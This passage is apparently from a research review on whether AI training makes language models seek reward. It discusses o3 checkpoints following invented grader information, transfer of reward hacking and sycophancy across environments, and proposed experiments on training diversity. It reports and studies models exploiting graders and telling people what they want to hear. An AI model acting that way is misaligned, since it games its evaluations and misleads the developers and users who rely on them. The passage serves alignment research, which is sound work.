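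The increase in the o3 checkpoints could have other causes. The late checkpoint mentioned the invented information in its reasoning more often, so it may have followed the grader more often only because it remembered the documents better. When the researchers kept only attempts in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference, the grader gap still appeared to grow, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pair that included the grader. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts in each of ten sets of tasks, so it leaves little evidence about that checkpoint.

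The further training might also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the team didn't broadly compare their performance on unrelated tasks before and after it. The team generally trained only one copy for each combination of beliefs. When they repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method and a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, although the runs shared most of their documents.

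The method resembles moving the coin in a test level, since the invented documents separate what the grader rewards from what the developer wants. Unlike with the coin, though, experimenters can't be sure that the change took effect, because the model may not believe a document or remember it at the right moment. A small grader gap could therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't believe or remember the documents.

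### More training or more varied training

The o3 results track a single training run over time, so they don't show how more varied training affects reward-seeking. The late checkpoint had more practice with graders, was more capable, and may have had more opportunities to discover flaws in the grading. Any of these could have increased reward-seeking even if the mix of tasks stayed the same. The team didn't train several models on different mixes of tasks, as the CoinRun experiments did with different shares of randomly placed coins.

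No published experiment appears to have varied the diversity of a language model's training while keeping the amount fixed and measured reward-seeking. The closest evidence is about reward hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy earned it no reward. Training it to exploit flaws in three areas increased hacking more than training it to exploit flaws in any one of them.

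We would expect this result if exploiting graders is a habit that carries over and builds up across environments, as the toy model assumes. But a model can exploit several kinds of grader without representing what they have in common. Training in three areas may also give the model more practice at exploiting graders overall, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

Other work supports the assumption that such habits carry over, at least in part. Models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) that had learned to cheat in one environment also cheated on two other sets of coding problems, though less often on the harder set. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar shift from exploiting one loophole to following whatever signal the evaluator makes easiest to optimize. Neither paper shows whether reasoning about the grader carries over better than ordinary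 skills do, and the effect of variety in the toy model depends largely on that comparison.

*Physics of RL* proposes experiments to test whether varied training makes language models seek reward. Researchers would choose tasks in which reasoning about reward helps, train a language model to reason that way occasionally, and then apply reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. They would test the model in the other environments to measure how much of each skill carried over. They would then train on groups of environments to see whether, with more environments, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was rarer at the start. The post reports no results.

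Researchers could isolate the effect of variety by training copies of the same model on 1, 10 and 100 kinds of task, with the same total number of attempts and equally accurate graders, and then comparing their grader gaps. With the total fixed, adding environments in the toy model would no longer give reasoning about reward more practice, but it would leave less practice for each local skill and so keep the skill gap open for longer. Training would still have to last long enough for reasoning about reward to become common, so a short experiment might find no effect of variety even if the toy model is right.
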